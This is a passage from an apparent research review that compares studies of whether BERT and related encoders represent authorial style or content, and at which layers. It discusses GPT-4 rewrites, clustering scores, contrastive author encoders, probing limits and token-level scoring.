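Banerjee and colleagues found that content dominates BERT's representations at every layer and that the style of individual authors barely shows, with no progression from style to content across the layers. Krauss and Schilling worked on both this study and the fable study, which used similar methods: BERT-base, texts rewritten by GPT-4, [CLS] vectors and the GDV. Yet the results differ on whether style shows and where content is clearest.

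### Ten openings in ten styles

Banerjee and colleagues took the first few lines of ten works, including *Twelfth Night*, *Jane Eyre*, *Three Men in a Boat* and *Angels and Demons*. They told GPT-4 to act as an expert in comparative literature and rewrite each opening in the style of each of the other nine authors. With the originals, this gave 100 texts. They repeated the procedure ten times to reach 1,000 because they wanted more texts than BERT-base has dimensions (768).

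Each round produces only 90 new texts, so the total reaches 1,000 only if every original appears ten times. The copies hardly affect the scores, since they account for 45 of the 4,950 pairs of texts in each class. But GPT-4 wrote 900 of the 1,000 texts, which affects what the author labels mean.

Every text has one label for its narrative and one for its author. The researchers used uncased BERT, which converts everything to lower case, so an author's capitalisation habits disappear before layer 1. They calculated the GDV for both sets of labels at each level. They also mapped the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible.

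On the maps, texts sharing a narrative formed compact groups with almost no outliers. The GDV for narrative was strongly negative and became more so in the later layers. Texts sharing an author formed no visible groups, and the GDV for author stayed close to zero or slightly above it. A positive value means that texts by the same author lay a little further apart than texts by different authors. A design in which every author covers every narrative pushes the author GDV towards zero. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that narrative content is the main feature distinguishing BERT's representations, and that BERT does not prominently encode style.

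The result for content is convincing, but the test was easy, because recognising these groups is closer to spotting paraphrases than to identifying a topic. All 100 texts of a narrative are versions of the same few lines, so they probably share characters, setting and most of the facts. GPT-4 may also have kept some of the original's phrasing and sentence order. In that case, some of Dickens's style would count as "content" in every version of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

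### Grouping by subject without labels

Other work finds that pretrained encoders group texts by subject without being trained to. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and related files. They averaged the last-layer hidden states for each sentence and clustered the sentences into five groups without using the source labels. They named each group after its most common source. With BERT-base, 87.7% of the sentences were in a group named after their actual source, compared with 53.7% for word2vec, an older method similar to GloVe.

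Many of the mistakes can be explained by topic. The subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars" was grouped with the Koran, and a legal phrase about viruses was grouped with the medical documents. Other mistakes had more to do with style. The subtitles group included 372 sentences from other sources, and 61% of these contained personal pronouns or question marks, compared with 40% of all sentences. One was "What is Avonex?", from a medical document. BERT's vectors therefore seem to reflect conversational style as well as subject. Aharoni and Goldberg stress that their categories, which they call "domains", differ in style and formality as well as topic, so their result is not evidence about content alone.

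Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, tried to separate style from content using two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many events in one style. They took 73 texts from each and had GPT-4o exchange the styles, in both French and English, so that the bus story appeared 73 times in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's news items appeared in Queneau's 73 styles. They then embedded the texts with 12 models, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, and measured how widely each set spread around its centre.

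Topic usually had the larger effect. Fénéon's originals (many topics, one style) spread more widely than Queneau's (one topic, many styles) in 9 of the 12 models for French and 11 for English. Queneau's styles differ from one another far more than those of most novelists, so this is good evidence that topic matters. The model closest to BERT among the 12 was DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to copy it. DistilBERT showed the larger effect of topic in English but not in French, a language it was not built for.

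Style also affected how widely the vectors spread. The news items spread more widely in all 12 models and both languages when they were written in many styles instead of one. Results for the bus story were mixed, and in English six models showed significantly less spread with varied styles. The details are uncertain because reducing vectors to two dimensions can distort distances. Still, the experiment better supports the view that topic outweighs style than the view that style barely registers.

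### Why the fables and the openings gave different results

| | Krauss and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 70 | 1,000 |
| Length | Whole fables, up to about 400 words | The first few lines of each work |
| Style labels | 7 text types | 10 authors |
| Content clearest | Layers 4 and 5 | Later layers |
| Style clearest | Layer 1 | No layer |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. Banerjee and colleagues cite the fable study as a sign that text types can cluster strongly, but Krauss and colleagues found only slight differences in distance and no clear clusters. The fables also became more distinct again in layers 10 to 12. In both studies, therefore, grouping by content improves towards the end of the model. The studies differ on whether the last layers group content better than the middle ones.

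The results on style most likely differ because GPT-4 had more freedom to change the fables than the openings. Its instructions for the fables allowed new settings, so the science fiction versions could share vocabulary that the other text types lacked. Rewriting an opening in the manner of Saki gives less reason to change its setting. The freer instructions would make text types easier to tell apart, but they would also make the fables harder to recognise, because versions of the same fable would share fewer words.

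Experiments on real novels also suggest that text type is closer to content than authorial style is. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained several language models to identify the author or genre of passages 20 to 50 words long. Removing punctuation or capital letters slightly reduced the larger models' accuracy on authors but hardly affected their accuracy on genres. Hicke and Mimno suggest that genre may depend more on broad topics than on fine details of language.

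Using more texts makes the GDV more precise but doesn't push it in a particular direction. The fable study had only 210 pairs of texts about the same fable and 315 pairs of the same text type, so chance could have moved the best layer up or down. The study of openings had 49,500 same-label pairs for each set of labels, but they all come from ten passages. Neither study can show that its result holds beyond its own ten stories.

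The short length of the texts probably made authorial style harder to detect. A fondness for semicolons, for example, may not show in a few lines but has more chances to appear in a whole fable. A few opening lines also usually set a scene without telling much of the plot, so the "content" reflected in the narrative groups may be characters, setting and mood.

None of this directly explains why content was clearest in later layers for the openings. Next-sentence prediction may have influenced the final [CLS] vector. Two versions of the opening of *Jane Eyre* could pass for parts of the same document, while a fable and its science fiction version probably could not. If so, the last layers would group the openings more tightly than the fables. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by having GPT-4 rewrite the fables in the styles of the ten authors and running them through the same model.

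### Whether the imitations differ from one another

The absence of clusters shows that style is "not prominently encoded" only if the texts contained ten distinct styles. GPT-4 wrote nine-tenths of the texts, and their author labels name the writers it was supposed to imitate. Banerjee and colleagues report no check that the imitations differ in style. If GPT-4's imitations of Brontë and Dickens read much alike, a score near zero is not evidence about how BERT encodes style.

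Research gives reason to worry about such imitations. *Beyond the surface* (2025) compared 45 GPT-4o imitations of Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley with the two writers' own work. It used stylometry, the statistical study of style, and its measures included the frequencies of the 1,000 most common words. GPT-4o reproduced some surface traits, but its imitations overlapped considerably with its ordinary prose, even when the prompt contained samples of the author's work.

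In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had three models imitate Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A classifier using only eight features could tell the imitations from the real texts about as accurately as a neural network. The most useful feature was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The imitations were more regular than the human writing.

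Newer models have the same difficulty. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon product reviewers. For most models, the imitations differed considerably from the real reviews and seemed to reflect the words and phrases that the model tends to use. Gemini 3 Pro produced the closest imitations, but it copied many sentences and phrases from the samples it was given.

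These studies mainly test whether an imitation resembles its target. The study of openings requires only that the ten imitations differ from one another, so caricatures would be enough. GPT-4's Shakespeare presumably uses words like "thou" and "hath", which should make him easy to tell from Dan Brown. The average score could still hide this difference, because only 9 of the 45 pairs of authors include Shakespeare.

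*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether imitations are recognisable, though its targets were ordinary writers. It used authorship attribution models, which predict who wrote a text, and counted how often the imitated writer was among their top five guesses. For blog posts by GPT-4o, this happened 39% of the time when the prompt included five samples of the person's writing and 17% when it included none. For news articles, the figure was 84% even without samples. GPT-4o had no examples of the journalists' styles in that condition, so the attribution models were probably relying on the subjects each journalist covers, although the test was meant to measure style.

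A simple, direct check would be to train an ordinary stylometric classifier on GPT-4's versions of some openings and test whether it recognises the imitated authors in versions of the others. Hicke and Mimno found that two traditional methods based on word counts beat chance at choosing between 27 authors, even on very short passages, so a few opening lines may be enough text. If the classifier failed, the texts would be a poor test of BERT. If it succeeded, either BERT's vectors would have lost the information or they would hold it in a form that the GDV doesn't detect.

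### Excerpts from genuine novels

In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) used real novels in their main experiments, which avoided the problem of imitation. They worked with decoders, which predict the next token and in which each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore reflect a whole excerpt, and they used it to represent the text. Most of their results come from Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers.

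They first trained linear probes to tell excerpts of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from excerpts of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. Accuracy was much lower in the early layers but exceeded 90% with longer excerpts and deeper layers. Part of this rise may come from using the last token's vector. The excerpts can end anywhere, so in the early layers this vector may mostly reflect whether the last token is a comma, a verb or part of a word. BERT's [CLS] vector avoids this problem, so the low early accuracy doesn't imply that BERT's early layers lack information about authors.

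A small neural network then had to choose between 13 books. With excerpts of 128 tokens it was right 75% of the time, while guessing would give about 8%. It confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors:

| Author | Confusion between the author's own books | Confusion with other authors' books |
|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 37.5% | 1.5% |
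| Twain | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Sarfati and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that the vectors encode an author's style. Plot and names could still account for much of the overall accuracy, because the probes were trained and tested on excerpts from the same books. The paper prints 15 sample excerpts from *Silas Marner*, each only 16 tokens long. Three name a character, and another mentions the weaver's loom. Excerpts eight times as long would usually contain such a clue.

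Two further results point to content. When the researchers shuffled all the tokens in the Eliot and Woolf excerpts, accuracy was still 97%, so the vocabulary was enough without the sentence structure. A probe trained to tell Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* from Hugo's *Ninety-Three* in French scored 79% in French and 82% on the English translations. A translation replaces the author's words but keeps the people, places and events, so the probe was probably using content at least partly.

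The confusion between books by the same author is better evidence of style, but such books often share a period and a social world. Austen's three appeared between 1811 and 1815 and all concern courtship and marriage. The network rarely confused Melville's *Moby Dick* and *Pierre*, which appeared only a year apart but have very different subjects, a whaling voyage and a family drama. This suggests that subject matter has a large effect.

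But period alone can't explain the pattern. Hawthorne's two novels and Melville's two all appeared in America between 1850 and 1852. Hawthorne's average confusion with the 11 books by other authors was 3.3%. Even if Melville's two accounted for all of that confusion, the rate for each would be about 18%, well below the 45.6% between Hawthorne's own novels.

The best way to separate an author's style from the features of a particular book is to test on a novel left out of the classifier's training data, as Hicke and Mimno did. Every method they tried was less accurate on these withheld novels, but their two best models still scored roughly 24% with 27 authors, about 6.5 times chance. Hiding proper nouns reduced those two models' accuracy on withheld novels by only about 9% and 4%. Some authorial style therefore carries over from book to book even without names, though it is much weaker than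 tests within the same book suggest. Hicke and Mimno fine-tuned their models for the task, so their results don't show how much of this information a frozen model already contains.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. Sarfati and colleagues consider it unlikely, because their small models could not continue substantial parts of the novels word for word. But a model may recognise a passage it can't reproduce. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model, correctly named the author of 33% of Hicke and Mimno's excerpts before any fine-tuning, and 88% of those by Dickens.

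Sarfati and colleagues also controlled for topic by having GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a nineteenth-century style on the same six themes, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear probes on Llama's vectors could tell the two models' prose apart. Topic can't easily explain this, although recurring character names might. If the difference is one of style, GPT models' own styles remain detectable even when they imitate another period. In the study of openings, GPT-4's own style would then appear in the texts under all ten author labels, making the supposed authors harder to tell apart.

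## The view that authorial style is spread over many layers

The studies of fables and openings used texts written by GPT-4 and tested a BERT model that had not been trained to recognise style. Other researchers train encoders to recognise authors, using large collections of writing by real people. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) study such encoders and argue that a writer's habits show at several linguistic levels, from vocabulary to the organisation of a whole text, and that comparing texts only at the last layer misses some of them. How far their results support this depends on what the encoders learn in training, because an encoder can also recognise authors by the subjects they write about.

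### Training an encoder to recognise authors

An author encoder starts as a pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa. Contrastive training then adjusts its parameters so that vectors for texts by the same author are closer together than vectors for texts by different authors. The only labels this training requires are names or usernames, so it can use millions of posts and reviews.

A common version takes three texts at a time: an anchor $a$, another text $p$ by the same author, and a text $n$ by someone else. Training tries to reduce the loss

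$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors and $m$ is a margin that the experimenter chooses. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the author's other text lies 0.3 from the anchor and the stranger's text lies 0.6 from it. The loss is then 0.2. It reaches 0 once the stranger's text is at least 0.5 further from the anchor than the author's own.

The trained encoder also works on authors who were not in its training data. To attribute an unsigned text, a user encodes it and ranks the candidate authors by distance. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (Kim, Zhang and Jurgens, 2025) lists other uses, such as detecting machine-generated text and disguising a writer's identity.

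The loss does not refer to style, so training will pick up anything that two texts by one person tend to share, including subject matter. If someone posts mostly about tomatoes, an encoder can match the posts by the word "tomato" without learning how that person writes.

### How topic leaks in

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, measured how much authorship overlaps with topic in posts from 100 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Two posts by the same author came from the same subreddit 56% of the time, compared with 1% for a post and a random post by someone else.

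They trained encoders on 210,000 sets of three posts: an anchor, another post by the same author, and a post by a stranger. They varied only where the stranger's post came from, which was anywhere in the collection, the anchor's subreddit, or the anchor's conversation. They then tested every encoder under all three conditions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which RoBERTa placed the author's other post closer to the anchor than the stranger's post. Guessing would give 50%.

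| Source of the stranger's post in training | Tested with same conversation | Tested with same subreddit | Tested with random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No author training | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| Anywhere | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| Same subreddit | 68 | 70 | 72 |
| Same conversation | 68 | 69 | 70 |

The 77% is probably the least informative result about style, even though it looks like the best. A rule that picks whichever post shares the anchor's subreddit, and guesses when both or neither do, would also score about 77% on random posts. The encoder had learned more than this rule, since it still scored 59% when the stranger's post came from the same conversation. But most of its advantage disappeared there, while the encoder trained on conversations scored about the same in all three tests.

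Choosing strangers from the same conversation partly reverses the topic cue, because the stranger's post always shares the anchor's conversation and the author's other post does so only 27% of the time. An encoder could therefore do well by preferring the post whose content is less like the anchor's. Wegmann and colleagues point out that such an encoder should do much worse on random posts, and theirs did not. Some content can still help within one conversation. If one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person is unlikely to have written both.

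They also tested whether a model would choose a text with matching style over one with matching content. For the anchor "gonna rain later i guess", one candidate, "shes late again lol", has the same casual style but different content. The other, "It will probably rain later", has the same content in a more formal style. RoBERTa without author training chose the style match 5% of the time. After training on conversations, it did so 42% of the time, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Nearly all of the improvement came from formality, which rose from 9% to 69%, and from simple versus complex wording, which rose from 1% to 24%.

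The result was different in an earlier form of the test, where content couldn't help. The encoder had to match two sentences to two others by style, and the sentences in each pair were paraphrases of each other. RoBERTa without author training was right 80% of the time, and author training lowered this to between 71% and 73%, though part of the fall may come from ambiguous test items. So a pretrained encoder can hold a good deal of stylistic information while content still determines which texts are closest. This fits Banerjee and colleagues' finding that texts group tightly by narrative.

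To see what their best encoder had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted 14,756 posts into seven clusters. Two posts by the same author fell into the same cluster 46.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% under random assignment. The differences they could see between clusters were mostly in punctuation. In one cluster, 97% of the posts had no final punctuation, compared with 37% elsewhere. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which almost no posts in the other clusters did. The type of apostrophe may depend more on the writer's phone than on writing habits. These features are already available in the input embeddings.

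### Removing content and removing style

In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested an encoder called UAR (LUAR in later papers). UAR encodes several short pieces of writing by one author and combines their last-layer vectors into a single vector. They trained separate versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction.

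They first tried to remove content from the training texts. The mildest treatment they used in all three domains hid every noun, and a harsher one hid nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of all tokens. When tested on unaltered text, the encoders trained without nouns scored about the same as before, and even the harsher treatment usually lowered scores only slightly. Hiding only proper nouns in the fan fiction training texts improved results in all three domains. Proper nouns make up 35% of the nouns in fan fiction, compared with 20% to 22% in the other two domains, so the encoder trained on unaltered fan fiction had probably relied on names that were useless elsewhere.

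The next experiment removed style instead, by having a language model paraphrase one set of texts. The encoder then had to find other texts by the same authors. The table reports mean reciprocal rank, the average score across searches, where a search scores 1 if the right author comes first, 1/2 if second, and 1/10 if tenth. The baseline is Sentence-BERT, a model trained to compare meaning.

| Texts | UAR, original | UAR, paraphrased | Sentence-BERT, original | Sentence-BERT, paraphrased |
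|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

After paraphrasing, UAR lost about 90% of its score on Reddit and Amazon, which is strong evidence that it depended on wording. Paraphrases that changed the meaning more did not cause noticeably larger drops, so damaged content is unlikely to explain the loss. However, UAR kept 43% of its score on fan fiction, possibly because character names survived the paraphrasing and the encoder could still use them.

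Wang and colleagues conclude that the vectors mostly capture style but still carry some topic. UAR was also better than Sentence-BERT at telling apart broad kinds of writing, such as poetry, song lyrics and social media posts, but worse at telling apart the topics of news articles. Yet training UAR on more authors made it better at recognising individuals and worse at recognising these broad kinds of writing. An encoder tuned to authorial style is therefore not necessarily good at distinguishing text types.

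Later researchers have tried to reduce the leak of content into style by choosing different authors who write about similar subjects, masking content words, or generating paraphrases with controlled differences in style. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) review this work in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* and doubt that style and content can be fully separated. They cite evidence that even features chosen as topic-neutral often correlate with topic.

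Their own comparison gives some indication of how much topic may still contribute. On company emails, an encoder from Wegmann and colleagues identified the right author 6.7% of the time, and one version of LUAR did so 18.0% of the time. Both scored 54.5% on a 2018 fan-fiction test that matches authors across different fictional worlds. The encoders had different training data, so topic is only one possible reason for the gap on emails.

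### Comparing texts at seven levels

LUAR uses only the last layer, and Alshomary and colleagues changed it to use every layer. Their main model is a six-layer distilled RoBERTa, a small model trained to copy the original. They attached a projection, a small trainable layer, to the input embedding and to each of the six layers, which gives seven vectors for each author's collection of texts. Each vector has its own contrastive loss, and training reduces the average of these losses. To compare two collections, the system calculates a cosine similarity at each level and combines the seven results into one score.

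They trained this model and ordinary LUAR on the three kinds of text that Wang and colleagues used, and tested each model on all three. They measured recall at 8, the percentage of searches in which the right author is among the eight closest candidates. With about 35,000 authors in the Amazon test data, guessing would almost never succeed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Last layer only | All seven levels |
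|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| Reddit | Amazon | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Amazon | Reddit | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 14.6 | 21.1 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon | 37.1 | 56.7 |

Using all the layers helped in every test on a new kind of text. The gain was under a point for models trained on Reddit, the largest and most varied collection, and almost 20 points for the model trained on fan fiction and tested on Amazon. When models were tested on the kind of text they were trained on, the extra layers lowered recall for Reddit and fan fiction and raised it for Amazon.

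The pattern was the same when ModernBERT replaced the distilled RoBERTa. For models trained on fan fiction, the extra levels raised recall on Amazon text from 32.4 to 63.5 but lowered it on fan fiction from 58.5 to 56.5. Alshomary and colleagues also extended Wegmann and colleagues' method to every layer. Across both methods and both base models, the extra levels helped in 15 of the 16 tests on new kinds of text.

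### What happens when a layer is left out

To find out which levels contribute to the gain from using them all together, Alshomary and colleagues dropped one level at a time from the combined score and recalculated recall, leaving the encoder unchanged. The table lists the levels whose removal made a clear difference.

| Trained on | Help on new kinds of text | Hurt on the training kind | Help most on the training kind |
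|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Amazon | 1 to 3 (on Reddit) | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Reddit | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Early layers helped the models with kinds of text that were not in their training data, while late layers helped with kinds that were. In the model trained on fan fiction, four layers that helped it recognise Amazon reviewers made it worse at recognising fan fiction writers.

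A second check gives broadly similar results. The researchers took 5,000 pairs of texts from each test set and counted how often each level gave unusually high similarity to texts by the same author or unusually low similarity to texts by different authors. Level 6 mattered most for familiar text, and early levels often mattered most for unfamiliar text. The results differ for the input embedding in the Reddit model. Dropping it improved recall on Reddit, yet it often gave strong, correct signals there. Both results are possible because a level can give such signals for many pairs and still worsen the ranking through its mistakes on others.

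The researchers also trained models without the input embedding's projection from the start. When trained on fan fiction and tested on Amazon, these models reached a recall of 53.0, compared with 56.7 for the full system and 37.1 for the last layer alone. The input embedding therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain. On fan fiction itself, training without the input embedding lowered recall slightly, from 51.8 to 51.4, whereas dropping it after training had raised recall. The layers adapt to one another during training, so removing one afterwards doesn't show how much information it could hold.

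### What the layers encode

Alshomary and colleagues also probed the two models trained on Reddit, using a benchmark of more than 200 datasets that cover morphology (the forms of words), syntax, meaning and discourse (how sentences connect). The last layer of ordinary LUAR was much stronger on morphology than on anything else. In the model with seven levels, morphology was clearest at layer 4 and syntax at layers 2 and 3. Discourse was clearest at layers 3 to 6 and at the input embedding, perhaps because words such as "however" can be detected directly there.

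At least one of the seven levels did better than LUAR's last layer in every area except morphology. This comparison favours the seven-level system, since the best of seven scores will often beat a single score even when the models are equally good. A comparison with LUAR's earlier layers would be fairer, because those layers may contain the same information without the new training.

The probes show that different kinds of linguistic information are easiest to read at different depths, but not that this information identifies authors. In their published abstract, Alshomary and colleagues appropriately say only that they "believe" these specialised layers help with new kinds of text.

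### Portable style or absorbed topic

One explanation for these results is that the early layers hold the features of style that a writer keeps from one subject to another, such as punctuation, spelling and favourite function words. An encoder can detect these features with little context, and they make up the clusters that Wegmann and colleagues found. If this explanation is right, the later layers lose some of this detail, so an encoder that uses only its last layer misses it.

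Alternatively, the late layers may have become too specialised. The last layer of an encoder trained on fan fiction may rely on that genre's names, plots and conventions, which don't help with Amazon reviews. The early layers would then look useful on Amazon mainly because the late ones do badly there.

Several results favour this second explanation. Alshomary and colleagues trained models on two kinds of text and tested them on the third. Ordinary LUAR scored 71.8 on Amazon reviews when trained on Reddit alone, but 53.5 when fan fiction was added to the training. The score of the version with seven levels fell much less, from 72.6 to 69.4. The Amazon reviews were the same in both cases, so the added fan fiction must have made the last layer's vectors less useful for them, though differences in batch size may have contributed.

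The ModernBERT results support the same conclusion. Using only the last layer, ModernBERT did better than the distilled RoBERTa on text from its training domain but worse in all four transfers from Amazon or fan fiction. From Amazon to fan fiction, for example, ModernBERT's recall was 27.9 and RoBERTa's was 34.6. ModernBERT, the larger model, seems to have fitted its training domain more closely. Models trained on Reddit didn't show this loss, perhaps because Reddit covers so many subjects.

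The choice of starting model may have added to the effect. Alshomary and colleagues name a version of distilled RoBERTa already trained on paraphrases, but their footnote links to the plain version. If they used the paraphrase version, its last layer would have encoded meaning more strongly than wording even before training on author labels began.

If late layers absorb topic, early layers should help less when training already controls for topic. The evidence is mixed. Alshomary and colleagues added extra levels to the method of Wegmann and colleagues, which controls for topic. With the distilled RoBERTa, recall in transfer from Reddit to Amazon fell from 79.5 to 75.8, which fits the prediction and was the only loss in the 16 tests. With ModernBERT, however, it rose from 79.7 to 82.3, and on Reddit itself the extra levels roughly doubled recall with both base models.

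The early layers might also be matching topics. A person who reviews guitar strings will probably review guitar picks too, and an encoder that preserves individual words can use the shared vocabulary to link the two reviews, even if it has never seen a review before. Testing on a new kind of text doesn't rule this out, because authors in the new collection still have favourite subjects. It only stops the encoder from using subjects it learned in training.

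Topic matching can't easily explain all of the gains, though. In the paraphrasing experiment, Sentence-BERT's score on the original Amazon reviews was 62% of UAR's, but on Reddit it was only 16%, so meaning alone is a far weaker clue to authors on Reddit. If the early layers mainly matched subjects, the model trained on fan fiction should have gained proportionally much more on Amazon than on Reddit. But the difference was small: recall rose by 53% on Amazon and 44% on Reddit. The early layers may therefore also capture writing habits that carry over from one kind of text to another.

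### Why this is not direct evidence about pretrained BERT

All these layers were trained further, with extra emphasis on the early ones. The loss at each level adjusts the layer at that level and every layer below it, so six of the seven losses adjust layer 1, while only one adjusts layer 6. This encoder's early layers may carry authorial style because the losses trained them to, whether or not they did so before. Its six layers also don't correspond one for one to BERT's twelve.

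The best evidence in these studies about an encoder without author training is RoBERTa's result in the top row of the Reddit comparison. With the topic held roughly constant, it picked the right author 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This agrees with the weak grouping by author in the study of openings, and the Reddit writers were real people. But the comparison used single posts, plain distances and RoBERTa's final output. Testing the claim that authorial style is spread through a pretrained model would require freezing the encoder, training only the seven projections on author labels, and scoring each level separately on topic-controlled texts.

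## The view that style is readable at every layer and used only at some

The fourth view is that probes can detect stylistic information at every layer of an encoder, but the encoder's output depends on that information only at some layers. The main evidence comes from encoders trained to recognise authors, so the output here is a score for how likely two texts are to share an author.

### Information that a model holds without using

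Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can find information that a model has no reason to use. Their models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some models trained only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help them with the task. Other models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The researchers then froze all the models and trained probes to tell past from present tense.

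The probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. For one recurrent network, they were right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same network started from random word vectors and was trained on the full dataset, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

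These models were simpler than BERT, but BERT can also carry unused information, because details of the wording at layer 0 can survive into later layers that don't need them.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured how this affected its word predictions. If BERT predicted words just as well without a property, it wasn't relying on that property, however accurately a probe could read it. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much word prediction depended on it. They didn't study style, but their result limits what any probing study can establish, because the layer where a probe reads style most accurately need not be one where style affects the output.

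### One encoder with two ways of comparing texts

In *HALvest-Contrastive*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024) created a setting where the use of style could vary while the encoder stayed the same. They collected 778,000 papers from HAL, a French open-access repository, and used the English ones to build sets of three passages. The anchor and the same-author passage come from different papers by exactly the same authors. The third comes from a paper in the same broad field by entirely different authors. About 51% of the sets involve a single author. In the rest, "authorial style" means the style of a team whose members may not all have written the text.

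Taking the passages from different papers weakens the clues from topic but doesn't remove them, because researchers tend to stay with their subjects from one paper to the next. Kulumba and colleagues tested this with BM25, a word-matching score used in search engines. With passages of four sentences, BM25 picked the same-author passage 79.3% of the time when that passage could come from the anchor's own paper, and 68.4% when it had to come from another paper. Guessing would give 50%, and with eight sentences BM25 still reached 78.2%, though Kulumba and colleagues describe the result as a failure of word matching.

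They then trained copies of ModernBERT-base on these passages, using the same data and the same loss and changing only how the model scores a pair of texts. The simplest copy takes the cosine similarity of the two texts' mean-pooled vectors:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(a,p) = \cos\big(\bar{h}^{a}, \bar{h}^{p}\big)$$

Another copy compares tokens directly, a method that search engineers call late interaction. For each token in the anchor, it finds the most similar token in the other text, then adds up these best similarities:

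$$s_{\text{token}}(a,p) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos\big(h_i^{a}, h_j^{p}\big)$$

Suppose the anchor has the tokens "however" and "results", and the other text has "however", "the" and "findings". The similarities for the anchor's "however" are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and those for "results" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The method skips punctuation marks, so a comma can affect the score only by influencing the hidden states of nearby words.

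As a compromise, Kulumba and colleagues also averaged short runs of neighbouring tokens, called patches, and compared the averages in the same way. The table gives recall at 20, the share of searches in which the right passage was among the 20 closest.

| Sentences per passage | Mean pooling | Token comparison | Two-token patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.280 | 0.284 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.485 | 0.497 |
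| 6 | 0.163 | 0.603 | 0.616 |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.690 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Token comparison found the right passage four times as often as mean pooling when passages had four sentences, and three times as often when they had ten. Averaging a few neighbouring tokens reduced recall only slightly. Even with patches of five tokens, recall on four-sentence passages was 0.478.

Some of this success probably comes from recognising the field. Among the wrong passages that the two-token model ranked highly, 61% came from the anchor's field, whereas only 20% of random pairs share a field. In training, each anchor is compared with 256 passages by other authors, only one of which was chosen to match its field, so an encoder can reject many of the others by subject.

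### How each score trains the encoder

Both copies learn by reducing the InfoNCE loss, which is low when the same-author passage $p$ scores higher than all the passages $n$ by other authors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between scores. Training works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each hidden state would affect the score. This quantity, the gradient, determines how the encoder's parameters change.

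With mean pooling, a small change to one of a text's $T$ hidden states moves the average by $1/T$ of that change. The gradient for token $t$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{mean}}}{\partial h_t^{p}} = \frac{1}{T}\,\frac{\partial s_{\text{mean}}}{\partial \bar{h}^{p}}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$, so every token in the text receives the same gradient, whether it is a technical noun or "the".

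With token comparison, a token in the other text affects the score only if some anchor token chose it as its best match. Writing $j^*(i)$ for the token that anchor token $i$ chose, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{token}}}{\partial h_j^{p}} = \sum_{i:\, j^*(i)=j} \frac{\partial \cos(h_i^{a}, h_j^{p})}{\partial h_j^{p}}$$

If token $j$ is not the best match for any anchor token, the sum is empty and the gradient is zero. In the example, "however" and "findings" receive gradients and "the" receives none. But every anchor token except punctuation has a best match, so each receives its own gradient.

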